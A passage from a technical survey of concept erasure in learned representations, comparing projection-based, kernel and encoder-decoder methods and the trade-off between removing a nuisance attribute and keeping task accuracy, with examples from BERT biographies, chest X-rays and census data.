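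In a second task, identifying jets of particles from top quarks, Pan compared this leakage with the error in the final physical estimate when the detector behaved in ways the statistical analysis had not allowed for. Across 18 models, the rank correlation between leakage and the largest such error was 0.036. Pan then specified the analysis in advance and repeated it on new data with three random seeds. Leakage fell substantially in all three runs, but the largest error rose in two of them.

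## Erasing a concept by projection

Concept erasure uses a predictor of the nuisance A to edit a representation h that has already been trained. The edit remains after the analyst discards the predictor, usually as a fixed matrix applied to h before anything else uses it. The edit changes h directly and is simple enough that researchers can prove what it removes, though for the best-known methods those proofs cover only linear predictors of A.

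### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). In each round, the analyst trains a linear classifier with weight vector w to predict A, computes the matrix

P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw)

and replaces every h with Ph. Since wᵀP = 0, the classifier now gives every example the same score. A new classifier can usually find another direction that still predicts A, so the analyst repeats the process on the projected vectors until new classifiers do no better than guessing the most common value. For a binary nuisance, each round deletes one dimension.

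Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of projection on GloVe word vectors, with a word's male or female associations as the nuisance. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, but a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which is also nonlinear, scored at chance. Words also kept many of their old neighbours. The correlation between a profession's original gender association and that of its 100 nearest words fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

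Many rounds can also damage the rest of the representation. On BERT vectors of biographies, projections from 300 classifiers lowered accuracy at predicting the person's profession from 80.9% to 75.2%. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that every projection shrinks h, eventually to zero. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection that removes the direction between the two group means. The single projection protected about as well against linear classifiers and changed words' neighbours less.

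### A minimax game over projections

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, search for the best projection directly. Their method, R-LACE, solves

min over θ, max over P: Σ loss(A, θᵀPh)

where the sum runs over the examples. The linear predictor θ minimises its loss, while P, which may delete only k directions, maximises that loss. This is a form of adversarial training in which a projection matrix takes the place of the encoder. An average of two projection matrices is generally not a projection, which makes the search difficult, so R-LACE also allows such averages during training. It then alternates between improving θ and improving P.

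With squared error as the loss, the game has an exact solution, and the best single direction to delete is the covariance between h and A. INLP deletes the direction of the regression weights, which is generally different. This difference helps explain why INLP needs so many rounds.

On BERT vectors of biographies, R-LACE lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 99.32% to 52.48% by deleting one direction. Always guessing the more common gender would give 53.52%. Deleting INLP's first direction left accuracy at 98.98%, and INLP needed about 100 directions to lower it to 53.21%. Deleting that many also lowered accuracy on profession from 79.14% to 71.94%, while R-LACE lowered it only to 78.86%. Erasure was again much less effective against nonlinear classifiers, which recovered gender from GloVe vectors with over 90% accuracy after R-LACE.

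For comparison, Ravfogel and colleagues trained BERT to predict professions while using gradient reversal to remove gender information. The adversaries' accuracy fell close to chance, but new classifiers recovered gender with over 99% accuracy, compared with 96.89% for a BERT trained without an adversary.

### LEACE and equal group means

Jensen's inequality shows that equal group means are sufficient for linear guardedness. They are also necessary. Let A be binary, with a proportion p of examples at A = 1, and let the predictor give the probability σ(b + w·h). If w = 0, the best constant guess is p. The gradient of the expected log loss with respect to w at that point is

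E[(p − A)h] = −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the group means. If they differ, moving w slightly towards μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, so a linear predictor can beat the constant guess.

An edit of the form r(h) = Ph + b changes the covariance with the nuisance from Cov(h, A) to P Cov(h, A). It achieves linear guardedness exactly when this product is zero, a condition that many matrices satisfy. *LEACE* derives the one that changes h least in mean square:

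r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of h, and W is a whitening matrix, which gives the data equal variance in every direction in which they vary. Q projects onto the directions that correlate with A after whitening, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula therefore subtracts the part of h that correlates with A. Erasing a nuisance with K values removes at most K − 1 dimensions. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 and still left accuracy above the majority baseline.

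For a binary nuisance, the formula has a simpler form. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of h (assumed invertible), c = Cov(h, A), and β = Σ⁻¹c, the weights from a least-squares regression of A on h. Then

r(h) = h − c [β·(h − μ)] / (β·c)

So LEACE also fits a nuisance predictor, β, and uses its output to set how far to move each vector. But it moves the vector along c, the direction between the group means, whereas INLP deletes the direction of the predictor's weights.

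A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let half the responses be long and half short. The first entry of h averages 1 for long responses and −1 for short ones, while the second averages 0 for both. Within each group, h is normally distributed, and its entries have variance 1 and covariance 0.8. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, −0.8).

| Edit | What remains | Best linear accuracy | Mean squared change |
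|---|---|---|---|
| None | (h₁, h₂) | 95% | 0 |
| INLP, one round | the component along (0.8, 1) | 68% | 0.83 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 50% | 3.00 |
| Projection along the mean difference | (0, h₂) | 50% | 2.00 |
| LEACE | (0.8h₂, h₂) | 50% | 1.36 |

INLP has to delete everything before a linear classifier's accuracy falls to chance. The last two edits both keep the second entry, but LEACE replaces the first entry with an estimate based on the second, which disturbs a later layer less than setting it to zero would.

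On BERT's biography vectors, LEACE reduced the accuracy of linear gender classifiers to chance and ran about 100 times faster than R-LACE. Accuracy on profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. A measure of how differently the profession classifier recognises women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited vectors. Linear guardedness applies to the pooled data, so a classifier can still predict gender within a profession. The INLP experiments partly addressed this by training each gender classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession.

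### What equal means leave behind

Let h be a single number, normally distributed with mean 0 in two equally large groups, but with standard deviation 1 in one group and 2 in the other. The means are equal, so h is already linearly guarded and LEACE leaves it unchanged. The two densities cross where

e^(−h²/2) = ½ e^(−h²/8)

which gives h² = (8 ln 2)/3, or |h| ≈ 1.36. A classifier that assigns smaller absolute values to the first group and larger ones to the second is right for 83% of the first group and 50% of the second, or about 66% overall. If h has ten independent entries like this one, the sum of their squares identifies the group with about 93% accuracy, and LEACE still changes nothing.

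A later layer can turn this difference in spread into a difference in means. Two ReLU units can compute max(h, 0) and max(−h, 0), which sum to |h|. This sum averages 0.80 in the first group and 1.60 in the second, so the next linear layer can use it. *LEACE* uses concept scrubbing to remove the linear information that reappears at each layer. Researchers fit and apply an eraser at the first layer, pass the edited activations to the second, fit a new eraser there, and continue to the last. They mainly use scrubbing to test whether a model relies on a concept. It remains unclear whether a model trained under such edits would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly instead.

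A linear classifier with more than two classes can also recover the group. Suppose it gives three classes the scores −h, 1.36 and h, and picks the class with the highest score. It picks the middle class exactly when |h| is below 1.36, so the chosen class alone is enough to identify the group with 66% accuracy. A two-class linear classifier can split the line only once, and its choices identify the group with at most 58% accuracy. The multiclass leak in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* arises in the same way, because the choice of class is a nonlinear function of h even though each score is linear.

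Even 58% is better than chance, which is possible because linear guardedness concerns convex losses such as cross-entropy, and accuracy is not convex. Accuracy can be much higher. Suppose h is 0 for every short response, −1 for 90% of long ones and 9 for the other 10%. Both groups average 0, yet the rule "long if h is below −0.5" is 95% accurate. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He et al.) makes the same point about AUC, which is 0.9 in this example for the linear score −h. *Null It Out* had defined guardedness by accuracy, so a representation can meet the LEACE standard and fail that earlier standard.

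The remaining gap between the group means in new data can also be substantial. If an eraser is fitted to n examples from each group of whitened vectors with 768 entries, each entry of the estimated mean difference has an error variance of about 2/n. The eraser deletes this estimated direction instead of the true one, so if the groups were originally far apart, their true means still differ by about √(2 × 767/n) standard deviations after the edit. For n = 1,000, that is 1.24 standard deviations, and if h is normal, an attacker with plenty of fresh data could identify the group with about 73% accuracy. For n = 100,000, the accuracy is about 52%. These calculations assume that new data come from the same distribution as the fitting data, which Ravfogel and colleagues call hard to achieve in practice.

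### When the probe relies on the wrong features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object to any use of a trained classifier, or probe, to locate a concept. They argue that a probe is likely to use main-task features that correlate with the concept, even when the concept's own features would allow perfect accuracy. Deleting whatever the probe uses can then destroy the task features, leave part of the concept in place, or both. The argument applies to adversarial training as well as to INLP.

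A small dataset shows how this can happen. Suppose the sign of the first entry of h gives the group and the sign of the second gives the task label. Most examples lie at (1, 1) in one group and (−1, −1) in the other. A few lie at (3, −1) in the first group and (−3, 1) in the second. The first entry alone separates the groups perfectly, with the nearest examples at distance 1 from the boundary. But a classifier that maximises this distance gives both entries equal weight, because that increases it to 1.41.

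Projecting out the direction (1, 1) leaves only the difference between the entries. The common examples all have a difference of 0, so their task label is lost. The rare examples have differences of 4 and −4, which still reveal their group. A second round of INLP deletes everything. Deleting the first entry instead would have kept the task label, although the label would still predict the group because the two are correlated.

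*LEACE* presents theory and experiments as evidence that INLP needlessly damages useful parts of h, and reduces the damage by making the smallest edit that equalises the means. It can still remove task information that correlates with the nuisance, which a variant called SPLINCE is designed to address. Pont and Garth instead separate the nuisance from the task in h before applying an existing eraser. This raised accuracy in the worst-served group by an average of 21.89 points at a similar level of leakage.

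### Matching whole distributions

Newer methods aim for marginal independence, which no later layer can undo. One approach is to map h into a richer set of nonlinear features and apply linear erasure there, but this protects only against predictors that are linear in those features. *LEACE* reports that erasers fitted with one kernel, and so one feature set, do not generalise well to other kernels.

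Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, keep the projection but change how they choose it. Their method, LEOPARD, learns a matrix U with r columns and replaces h with UUᵀh. One term in the loss keeps the columns perpendicular and of unit length, which prevents the edit from mapping every input to the same vector. The other term is the maximum mean discrepancy between the edited groups, computed with Gaussian kernels. In the full population, this discrepancy is zero only if the groups have identical distributions. They get better results when they apply a version of LEACE first, because the discrepancy term alone is slow to remove strong linear signals.

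On BERT's biography vectors, keeping 150 of 768 dimensions lowered a neural network's accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the majority baseline of 53.5%. Accuracy on profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions, both accuracies were 54.1%. On tweets with race as the nuisance, LEOPARD did worse than two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM. With 15 dimensions, its accuracy was 57.2% on race and 70.2% on sentiment, compared with 53.7% and 73.9% for KRaM. A projection can remove a nonlinear pattern only by deleting every direction the pattern depends on, which may also remove a lot of other information. The method also requires a nuisance with separate categories, so it does not apply directly to length measured in words.

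Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a nonlinear edit. Their measure of dependence is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between nonlinear features of h and of A. For suitable kernels, it is zero only if h and A are independent. With n examples, the estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH)/n²

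where K contains the similarity of every pair of representations, L contains the similarity of their nuisance values, and H subtracts averages.

Obliviator alternates between two steps. It first trains an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and A while keeping the HSIC high with the original representation, the previous round's output and, if available, the task label Y. It then finds features that correlate strongly with the information to be kept and have zero estimated covariance with kernel features of A, and passes them to the next round. Measuring how well A and Y can be recovered after each round gives a curve of utility against erasure, so developers can see how much utility is lost with each further reduction in leakage.

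Akbari and colleagues tested fine-tuned BERT on three tasks. After the best earlier method, the nuisance could still be predicted 12 to 14 points above chance, while Obliviator brought this down to about chance on all three. With frozen BERT and no task labels, earlier methods left it 8 to 12 points above chance. The loss of task accuracy varied between models. With task labels, Obliviator removed gender from DeepSeek-7B's biography vectors with only a mild loss of accuracy on profession. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between erasing the nuisance and keeping task accuracy partly reflects how a model encodes the two properties, and not necessarily a link between them in the world. The trade-off worsened when they sampled tweets so that race and sentiment were more strongly correlated.

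### An encoder and a decoder that knows the nuisance

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, published a simpler method in October 2026. An encoder converts h into a code z = e(h), and a decoder reconstructs h from z and the true value of A. The loss is

L = E‖h − d(z, A)‖² + λ HSIC(z, A)

Moyer and colleagues' method uses the same kind of decoder. Developers keep z, and they can also give the decoder a different value of A to produce a version of h with the nuisance changed.

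The guarantee starts from the assumption that h = f(U, A), where U is everything other than the nuisance, U is independent of A, and no two combinations of U and A produce the same h. Suppose training achieves perfect reconstruction and exact independence between z and A. Because z is a function of h,

I(h; z) = I(A; z) + I(h; z | A) = 0 + H(h | A) − H(h | z, A)

When reconstruction is perfect, the last term is zero, so the code retains H(h | A) = H(U) bits about h. This is the most that a function of h can retain if it is independent of A. Simai and colleagues prove this for discrete variables and also bound the loss of U when reconstruction is imperfect.

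The theorem assumes independence and proves that everything else is preserved. As Simai and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that training reaches independence. It also does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. Suppose z records whether two fair coin flips, U and A, match. As in the earlier coin-flip example, z is independent of A, and a decoder that receives A can recover U. Both conditions hold, yet changing A alone changes z. To prove that the decoder can switch the nuisance correctly, Simai and colleagues assume that no relabelling of U's values preserves its distribution, which excludes such cases.

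The table compares results for frozen BERT on the biographies. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured the first five rows, and Simai and colleagues measured the last three with a deeper neural network as the probe.

| Method | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
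| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator without task labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator with task labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56% | about 74% |

The new method outperformed Obliviator even though it did not use profession labels during erasure. The figures are somewhat favourable to every method, because Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for each. Results from other types of probe were similar on the biographies but varied more on tweets. When the task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, a neural network recovered race from the code with 52.9% accuracy and a nearest-neighbour classifier with 57.3%, against a baseline of 50.1%.

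They also tested for dependence without a probe, by comparing the HSIC with its values after randomly shuffling A. They ran this test on 20 separate samples, with a false-positive rate of about 5%. For the mention task, it detected dependence between the code and race in none of the samples of 1,000 tweets, 4 of the samples of 2,000 and 13 of the samples of 5,000. For unedited BERT, it detected dependence in every sample. Erasure weakened the dependence considerably, but an auditor with only 1,000 tweets would have missed what remained.

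### Limits of perfect erasure

A reversible edit removes no information, even if probes perform badly on the result. Simai and colleagues tested this on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B, with prompt toxicity as the nuisance. Fresh probes recovered toxicity with 86.8% accuracy from the original activations. An edit that shifts toxic activations to match the mean and covariance of non-toxic ones reduced this to 71.3%, but undoing the edit with its known inverse raised it to 84.9%. Their own method, which compresses the activations into a smaller code and has no inverse, left accuracy at 77.1%, well above the 50% expected by chance. Part of this leakage may come from the prompt's topic, which alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy.

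If content worth keeping depends on the nuisance, no method can keep all of that content and erase the nuisance completely. Simai and colleagues simulated data with three hidden factors and varied how strongly A depended on one of them. At every strength, A could be predicted from their code only at near-chance accuracy. The two unrelated factors remained almost perfectly recoverable, but the third became steadily harder to recover as A depended on it more strongly.

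Computation may also limit erasure. *LEACE* conjectures that no efficient method can hide A from every nonlinear predictor without damaging the rest of h, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. The argument is that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, h could contain A in encrypted form, and an eraser that could not decrypt it could not identify what to change. Developers who know how the data arose may be able to break the link between A and h at its source.

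## When the nuisance is correlated with the task

Most of the methods described so far try to make the nuisance A unpredictable from the representation h across a whole dataset. If A is associated with the task label Y, any h that meets this goal and still predicts Y must contain information about A among examples with the same label. Developers therefore have to choose whether to remove dependence on A across the dataset or within each label.

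Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around a lung, by inserting a chest tube, so the tube and the diagnosis are correlated in chest X-rays. In CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, 88% of the images with a chest tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the images without one. A model that detects pneumothorax from the tube will miss patients who have not yet been treated. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He et al.) uses these images to study concept erasure when the association is this strong.

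### Why the two kinds of independence conflict

Let Y be 1 for images that show a pneumothorax, and let A be 1 for images with a tube. Write π₁ and π₀ for the proportion of pneumothoraces among images with and without a tube, so that π₁ − π₀ is about 0.77. Suppose h is conditionally independent of A. For any set B of representations, let g₁ and g₀ be the probabilities that h falls in B when there is a pneumothorax and when there isn't. These probabilities are the same with and without a tube, so

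P(h in B | A = a) = g₀ + π_a(g₁ − g₀)

and the two groups differ by (π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀). For example, a detector that flags 90% of pneumothoraces and 10% of other images, regardless of tubes, flags about 80% of the images with a tube and 19% of those without.

Marginal independence requires this difference to be zero for every set B. Since π₁ and π₀ differ, g₁ must equal g₀ for every B, so h has the same distribution for both diagnoses and is useless for the task. A representation that is independent of A but informative about Y must therefore depend on A given Y.

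The conflict disappears if π₁ = π₀, because h = Y then satisfies both standards. Even then, marginal independence doesn't guarantee conditional independence. In the earlier coin-flip example, h amounts to Y XOR A (1 when the two differ and 0 when they match), so it is independent of A marginally but not given Y.

The linear version follows from the law of total covariance. Let q be the proportion of images with a pneumothorax. Among images with label y, let ρ_y be the proportion with a tube, μ_y the mean of h, and c_y the covariance of h and A. Then

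Cov(h, A) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The first two terms come from dependence within each diagnosis. The third arises because the diagnosis is related to both h and A. Linear guardedness makes the left side zero. If A and Y are associated and the mean of h differs between diagnoses, the third term is not zero, so c₀ and c₁ can't both be zero. Within at least one diagnosis, the mean of h must then differ between images with and without a tube.

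We can calculate this difference in a simple case. Suppose a linear score is d higher on average when there is a pneumothorax, with or without a tube. For images with and without a tube to have equal mean scores, a tube must lower the average score by (π₁ − π₀)d = 0.77d among images with the same diagnosis. The average scores are then as follows.

| | No pneumothorax | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
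| No tube | 0 | d |
| Tube | −0.77d | 0.23d |

Both rows average 0.11d when the cells are weighted by frequency. But a treated pneumothorax now scores only 0.23d higher than an image with neither condition. He and colleagues give a formula for the effect on AUC when scores are normally distributed with equal variances. If the AUC for separating the diagnoses is 0.90 within each group, the formula gives only 0.62 for treated pneumothoraces against images with neither condition.

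### A lower bound on errors

Marginal independence of h guarantees demographic parity, which means that a classifier predicts Y = 1 equally often in both groups. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that any classifier with this property satisfies

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

where e₀ and e₁ are its error rates in the two groups, and π₀ and π₁ are the groups' base rates, the true proportions with Y = 1. The proof is short. In each group, the proportion of positive predictions can differ from the base rate only because of errors, so the difference is at most that group's error rate. Under parity, both groups have the same proportion s of positive predictions, and

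|π₀ − π₁| ≤ |π₀ − s| + |s − π₁| ≤ e₀ + e₁

For the chest X-rays, the error rates on images with and without a tube must add up to at least 0.77, so at least one group has an error rate of 38% or more. The bound doesn't weight the groups by size, so the overall error rate can be much lower. For example, a classifier that made no errors on images without a tube would label 11% of each group positive and be wrong on at least 77% of the images with a tube. Because only about 7% of the images have a tube, its overall error rate could be as low as 5.7%.

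If the classifier satisfies parity only approximately, the bound falls by the remaining difference between the groups' prediction rates. Parikh and colleagues compared 2,040 evaluations of trained models with this relaxed bound, and none fell below it.

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) proves that when test and training data follow the same distribution, a representation learning method harms performance if it removes sensitive information that ordinary training would have kept. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses criteria that a perfect classifier can satisfy even when base rates differ, including equalized odds, which requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates in the two groups. Conditional independence of h guarantees equalized odds.

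In these results, an error is a disagreement with the recorded label. If the labels are biased against one group, some of the errors required for parity may correct biased labels.

### What LEACE left within each diagnosis

He and colleagues consider a hospital that shares embeddings of its X-rays instead of the images so that others can train pneumothorax detectors. For some of the images, an attacker knows whether the patient had a tube, and the attacker tries to infer this for the rest.

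The attacker can predict tubes from h in two ways. The first is imputation, which means guessing from the diagnosis alone. Its best possible AUC is 0.5 + |π₁ − π₀|/2, or 0.886 here. The second uses conditional leakage, which is any information h contains about tubes among images with the same diagnosis. If h is independent of A given the diagnosis, no attacker can exceed 0.886, so a higher AUC proves conditional leakage. A lower AUC does not rule it out, so a predictor that uses only Y is of limited use as a baseline.

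The main embeddings came from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. He and colleagues used separate patients to fit the eraser, train the attackers and test them. They compared LEACE, which equalises the means of the two groups overall, with their own task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which equalises them within each diagnosis. The table gives AUCs. The attacks could use either logistic regression or a neural network, except in the third row.

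| Test | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting tubes from h | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Predicting tubes within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The LEACE embeddings would pass two common audits. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as LEACE guarantees, and the attack from h alone scored 0.804, below the 0.886 obtainable from the diagnosis. Within each diagnosis, however, the attack still scored 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), above the 0.578 threshold that He and colleagues had set for a real signal, based on attacks trained with shuffled tube labels.

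LEACE also lowered the linear detector's AUC by 0.176. About 73% of this loss came from comparisons between an image with a tube and an image without one, where the simple case above predicts the damage. The detector ranked a treated pneumothorax above an image with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube 95% of the time before erasure and 61% afterwards. For untreated pneumothoraces the figure fell from 89% to 81%, so the detector got worse even at finding the patients whom a tube-dependent model would miss. The neural network's AUC fell by only 0.021, which indicates that LEACE hid the association from linear models more than it removed it.

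Another method in the study made leakage worse. It regresses the embeddings on the sensitive attribute A and subtracts the fitted part, using each image's own value of A. Part of the difference between the average embeddings of images with and without a tube comes from the diagnosis, so the subtraction moves images with a tube too far, in a consistent direction, relative to other images with the same diagnosis. A neural network's AUC for predicting tubes within a diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944 on RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 on BiomedCLIP, an image model trained on biomedical pictures and captions.

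### Why preserving the task signal is not enough

SPLINCE was designed to limit the damage to the task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, look for the matrix P that changes h least while meeting two conditions:

P Cov(h, A) = 0 and P Cov(h, Y) = Cov(h, Y)

The first condition is linear guardedness, and the second is that the covariance with the task label stays unchanged. For a binary nuisance and label, both conditions can be met unless the covariances with the nuisance and with the label point in the same or opposite directions.

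SPLINCE can't avoid the conflict, because the total-covariance formula also applies to the edited representation. It preserves Cov(h, Y), and therefore the difference between μ₁ and μ₀. If A and Y are associated, the within-label covariances must be large enough to cancel the third term.

SPLINCE may not improve task performance over LEACE if developers retrain the final layer, because both delete the same directions. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections, P₁ and P₂, delete the same directions, a linear model retrained without regularisation makes identical predictions after either one. The vectors h and P₂h differ only along deleted directions, so P₁h = P₁P₂h. A linear map can therefore compute either edited vector from the other, and a linear model can use both equally well. On the chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that the results of retrained linear models differed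 by at most 0.009 between LEACE and SPLINCE.

The choice does matter when the final layer stays fixed or developers retrain it with regularisation. Holstege and colleagues varied how strongly gender was associated with being a professor in a set of biographies, and tested the models on data without the association. SPLINCE was more accurate than LEACE as the association grew stronger.

They also edited the last layer of Llama models, without retraining, to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-point increase in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59 before the edit, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE. For the factual score, the corresponding multipliers were 15.7, 12.1 and 24.3. SPLINCE made the model rely more on factual gender than it had before, so preserving a covariance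 doesn't necessarily preserve behaviour. In Llama 3 8B, the factual multiplier fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE and to 13.4 with SPLINCE.

### Erasing within each label

TC-LEACE replaces the condition Cov(h, A) = 0 with c₀ = 0 and c₁ = 0. It applies LEACE to a nuisance with two components, one for each label:

T_y = A − ρ_y if Y = y, and 0 otherwise

Since Cov(h, T_y) equals P(Y = y)c_y, removing the covariance with both components removes the covariance within both labels. The edit deletes at most two dimensions. Fitting it requires examples with both labels, but developers can then apply it to new embeddings without knowing A or Y. What remains of the overall covariance is

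Cov(h, A) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(h, Y)

which is exactly what conditional independence would leave.

On the chest X-rays, TC-LEACE reduced the linear detector's loss from 0.176 to 0.042. Detection also improved for untreated pneumothoraces, from an AUC of 0.808 to 0.854, so the gain did not come only from letting the detector use tubes again. The attack within each diagnosis was about as successful as after LEACE. The attack from h alone was more successful after TC-LEACE (0.857 against 0.804), and an auditor who looked only at that result would wrongly conclude that TC-LEACE leaks more about tubes beyond the diagnosis.

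TC-LEACE therefore preserved more of the task, but it did not stop nonlinear attacks. Even the linear guarantee held only roughly for new patients. The logistic attack was slightly stronger after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, probably because the eraser had only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers directly to the released embeddings, logistic attacks within the two diagnoses scored 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. Some of the leakage after LEACE therefore comes from its target and would remain even with unlimited data.

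To see how much the result depends on the strength of the association, He and colleagues repeated the comparison on CelebA, which contains about 200,000 face photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "blond hair". They tested 85 pairs of attributes, with one as the task and the other as the nuisance, on embeddings from four image models. The difference in base rates ranged from 0 to 0.684. After LEACE, the average AUC for predicting the nuisance within each task label was between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the image model. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original advantage over chance.

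Most pairs were only weakly associated, and LEACE did little harm to linear task models. The AUC loss from comparisons between groups averaged 0.011 to 0.014, and 0.031 to 0.039 for the most strongly associated third of pairs. TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss in that third but made it very slightly worse in the least associated third, where it deletes an extra direction for no benefit. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence for TC-LEACE is so far limited to strong associations, and its only realistic test has been on one pair of attributes in the X-rays.

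Before using LEACE, developers can estimate how much it will reduce performance. He and colleagues applied their AUC formula to the unedited embeddings and predicted the loss between groups on CelebA with an average error of about 0.003. On the X-rays, they predicted a loss of 0.146 and measured 0.128.

### Aligning whole groups or groups within labels

Parikh and colleagues made the same comparison for representations learned during training, aiming to match whole distributions. They used fair normalizing flows, invertible networks that learn to map different groups to similar distributions. Marginal alignment matches the groups overall, and conditional alignment matches them within each task label.

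One of their five tabular datasets comes from the Dutch census. The task is to predict whether a person has a high-level occupation, and the nuisance is sex. To strengthen the association, they removed half of the women with such occupations from the data, which left base rates of about 20% for women and 62% for men. In the table, the parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, and the equalized-odds gap is that difference among people with the same label.

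| Training | Task AUC | Probe AUC for sex | Probe AUC within labels | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Marginal alignment | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Conditional alignment | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

After marginal alignment, an ordinary probe would detect almost no information about sex in the representation. Within each label, however, sex was slightly easier to predict than before, and the errors had become much more unequal. Conditional alignment barely reduced accuracy on the task. Sex was still fairly easy to predict from the representation as a whole, as it must be from any accurate representation when the base rates are 42 points apart.

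The results did not always follow this pattern. On the COMPAS arrest data, marginal alignment reduced the equalized-odds gap from 0.15 to 0.11. This is consistent with the theory, which rules out a gap of zero for an informative score but doesn't require the gap to be larger than an ordinary model's. On a small dataset on crime in US communities, conditional alignment increased the gap from 0.20 to 0.28, but that estimate is unreliable because one group had fewer than 80 test examples with one of the labels.

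Parikh and colleagues also tried to remove information about sex from models that detect oedema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in CheXpert, another collection of chest X-rays. After gradient reversal, probes still recovered sex with an AUC of about 0.95, and conditioning the adversary on the diagnosis made no real difference. Yet the equalized-odds gap with the ordinary adversary was only 0.03 to 0.04, so a small fairness gap is poor evidence that a representation is free of the nuisance.

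Parikh and colleagues then compared 51 configurations of many methods on oedema, with one training run each. Before any removal, the strongest probe had an AUC of 0.961 for sex, and the task AUC was 0.840. After LEACE, the probe's AUC was still 0.962 to 0.963, because nonlinear probes could recover what linear ones missed. Obliviator reduced the probe's AUC to between 0.500 and 0.514, but task AUC fell to about 0.75. A penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy, at one of its five settings, also brought the probe close to chance, with a task AUC of at least 0.80. Single runs can't establish a ranking, and they warn against reading these results as general failures of the methods.

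In a separate test with three training runs, conditional alignment lowered the probe's AUC within diagnoses from 0.98 to 0.59 for oedema and 0.62 for cardiomegaly, while task AUC fell by less than 0.01. Marginal alignment lowered task AUC only slightly more. The base rates differed by only about 10 percentage points for oedema and 8 for cardiomegaly, so the two targets conflicted much less than in the census data.

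### When base rates change after training

A model's users may have different base rates from its training data, for instance because a disease becomes more common among men. Suppose the base rates change but the inputs look the same as before for each combination of Y and A. With a fixed encoder, the distribution of h in group a is

p(h | a) = π_a p(h | Y = 1, a) + (1 − π_a) p(h | Y = 0, a)

The change affects only the weights π_a. Conditional independence depends only on the two distributions being mixed, so it still holds. Marginal independence generally depends on the weights too, so it can fail even if the model stays the same.

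Parikh and colleagues tested this by training models on data with equal base rates and evaluating them on data with increasingly different rates. With marginal alignment, the parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. With conditional alignment, the equalized-odds gap stayed low (0.05 at the start and 0.03 at the end), while the parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32. The stability guarantee does not cover changes in how the inputs look, such as a new scanner that affects one group's images more than another's.

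### Networks that infer the group to equalise it

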